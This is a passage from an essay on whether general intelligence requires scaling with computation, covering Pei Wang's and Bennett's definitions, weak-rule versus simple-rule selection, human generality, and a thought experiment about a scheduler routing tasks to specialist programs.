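The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system has to act in real time, with limited memory and processing power, on problems it may not have the knowledge to solve. By this definition, AIXI's unlimited computation does not count toward its intelligence, and a faster processor alone does not make a machine more intelligent.

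Wang's definition still comes close to one half of Majeed's requirement, that performance should decline gracefully as resources shrink. An agent that adapts well under tight limits should also cope when those limits get tighter. But the definition doesn't require the agent to improve when it gets more resources.

Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds on Wang's definition. He considers a system an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, and he counts both the data and the energy that it needs. He writes success as

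f₃(f₂(f₁)),

where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, including the people who judge the result. Changing the hardware can change the result even when the software stays the same. A claim that an agent scales is therefore always a claim about software and hardware together.

Bennett treats scale as one of three design principles. Scale-maxing means adding computation, data and parameters. Simp-maxing means preferring the simplest model that fits, as AIXI does. W-maxing, which he favours, means choosing the weakest, or least restrictive, rule that meets the requirements. Suppose a cook knows that a guest enjoyed three vegetarian soups. "Serve vegetarian soup" and "serve vegetarian food" both fit the evidence, but the second is weaker because it permits more dishes.

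In experiments on binary arithmetic, choosing weak rules improved the rate of generalization by 110% to 500% compared with choosing simple ones. This large gain came from a better principle rather than more hardware, but binary arithmetic is a very small domain, and a weak rule is not always safe.

Bennett accepts that scaling will eventually work, but adds that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". He wrote that scaled-up models like GPT-4 struggle with novelty "and always will". The ARC-AGI-3 scores count against applying that prediction to today's systems. However, he had already classed o3 as a hybrid of search and approximation, and he expected progress from such combinations.

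### Could an agent be general without scaling?

The human brain is the best evidence that a general agent doesn't need to scale with its hardware. People can learn almost any job, even though they can't add neurons when they face a harder problem.

People do scale in another way. Chess players usually play better with an hour than with a minute, and most still play sensibly with a minute. People also use paper, computers and other people to extend what they can do. As one of the hosts told Sutton and Javed, the brain has hardly evolved in 10,000 years, while human knowledge has grown enormously. The rise in human population from a few million to about eight billion contributed to that growth.

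Tight limits on communication may even have helped make people general. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people communicate so slowly, relative to how much they can think, that they have to form deep models and compact abstractions. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of data may have less need for them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data do seem able to reason with human abstractions, but the researchers are unsure whether this is enough.

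Generality and scalability are separate properties. A program could match a person at every task on one particular computer and still fail to start on a slower one. Majeed seems to treat scalability as part of generality when he describes a general algorithm as one that can adapt to "different situations and hardware".

Majeed also allows that a general agent might be nothing more than a scheduler, which recognizes each task and passes it to the best of many specialized programs. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the intelligence lies in the scheduler or the specialists, because the complete system is what shows general intelligence. (By the same reasoning, Astra's harness would count as part of the agent.)

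If the specialists follow fixed procedures, a faster processor doesn't help them solve anything new. More storage lets the system handle new kinds of task, as long as someone supplies more specialists. Suppose there are a million kinds of task, and the nth most common comes up 1/n as often as the most common. A scheduler with specialists for the most common kinds could handle the following share of requests.

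| Specialists | Requests covered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

With all million specialists, the scheduler would be fully general in this closed world, and further computation would not improve it. In a big world, where new kinds of task keep appearing, it would have to create new specialists to stay general. That would take computation, but a fixed amount might be enough if new tasks appeared slowly.

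Generality therefore doesn't require an agent to benefit from better hardware, although an agent whose tasks have different deadlines must handle different amounts of thinking time. The need to benefit from better hardware comes from how people build AI. Developers have to start with a less capable system and decide whether a larger version is worth paying for, and they can learn much more from a small version if its design improves predictably with computation.
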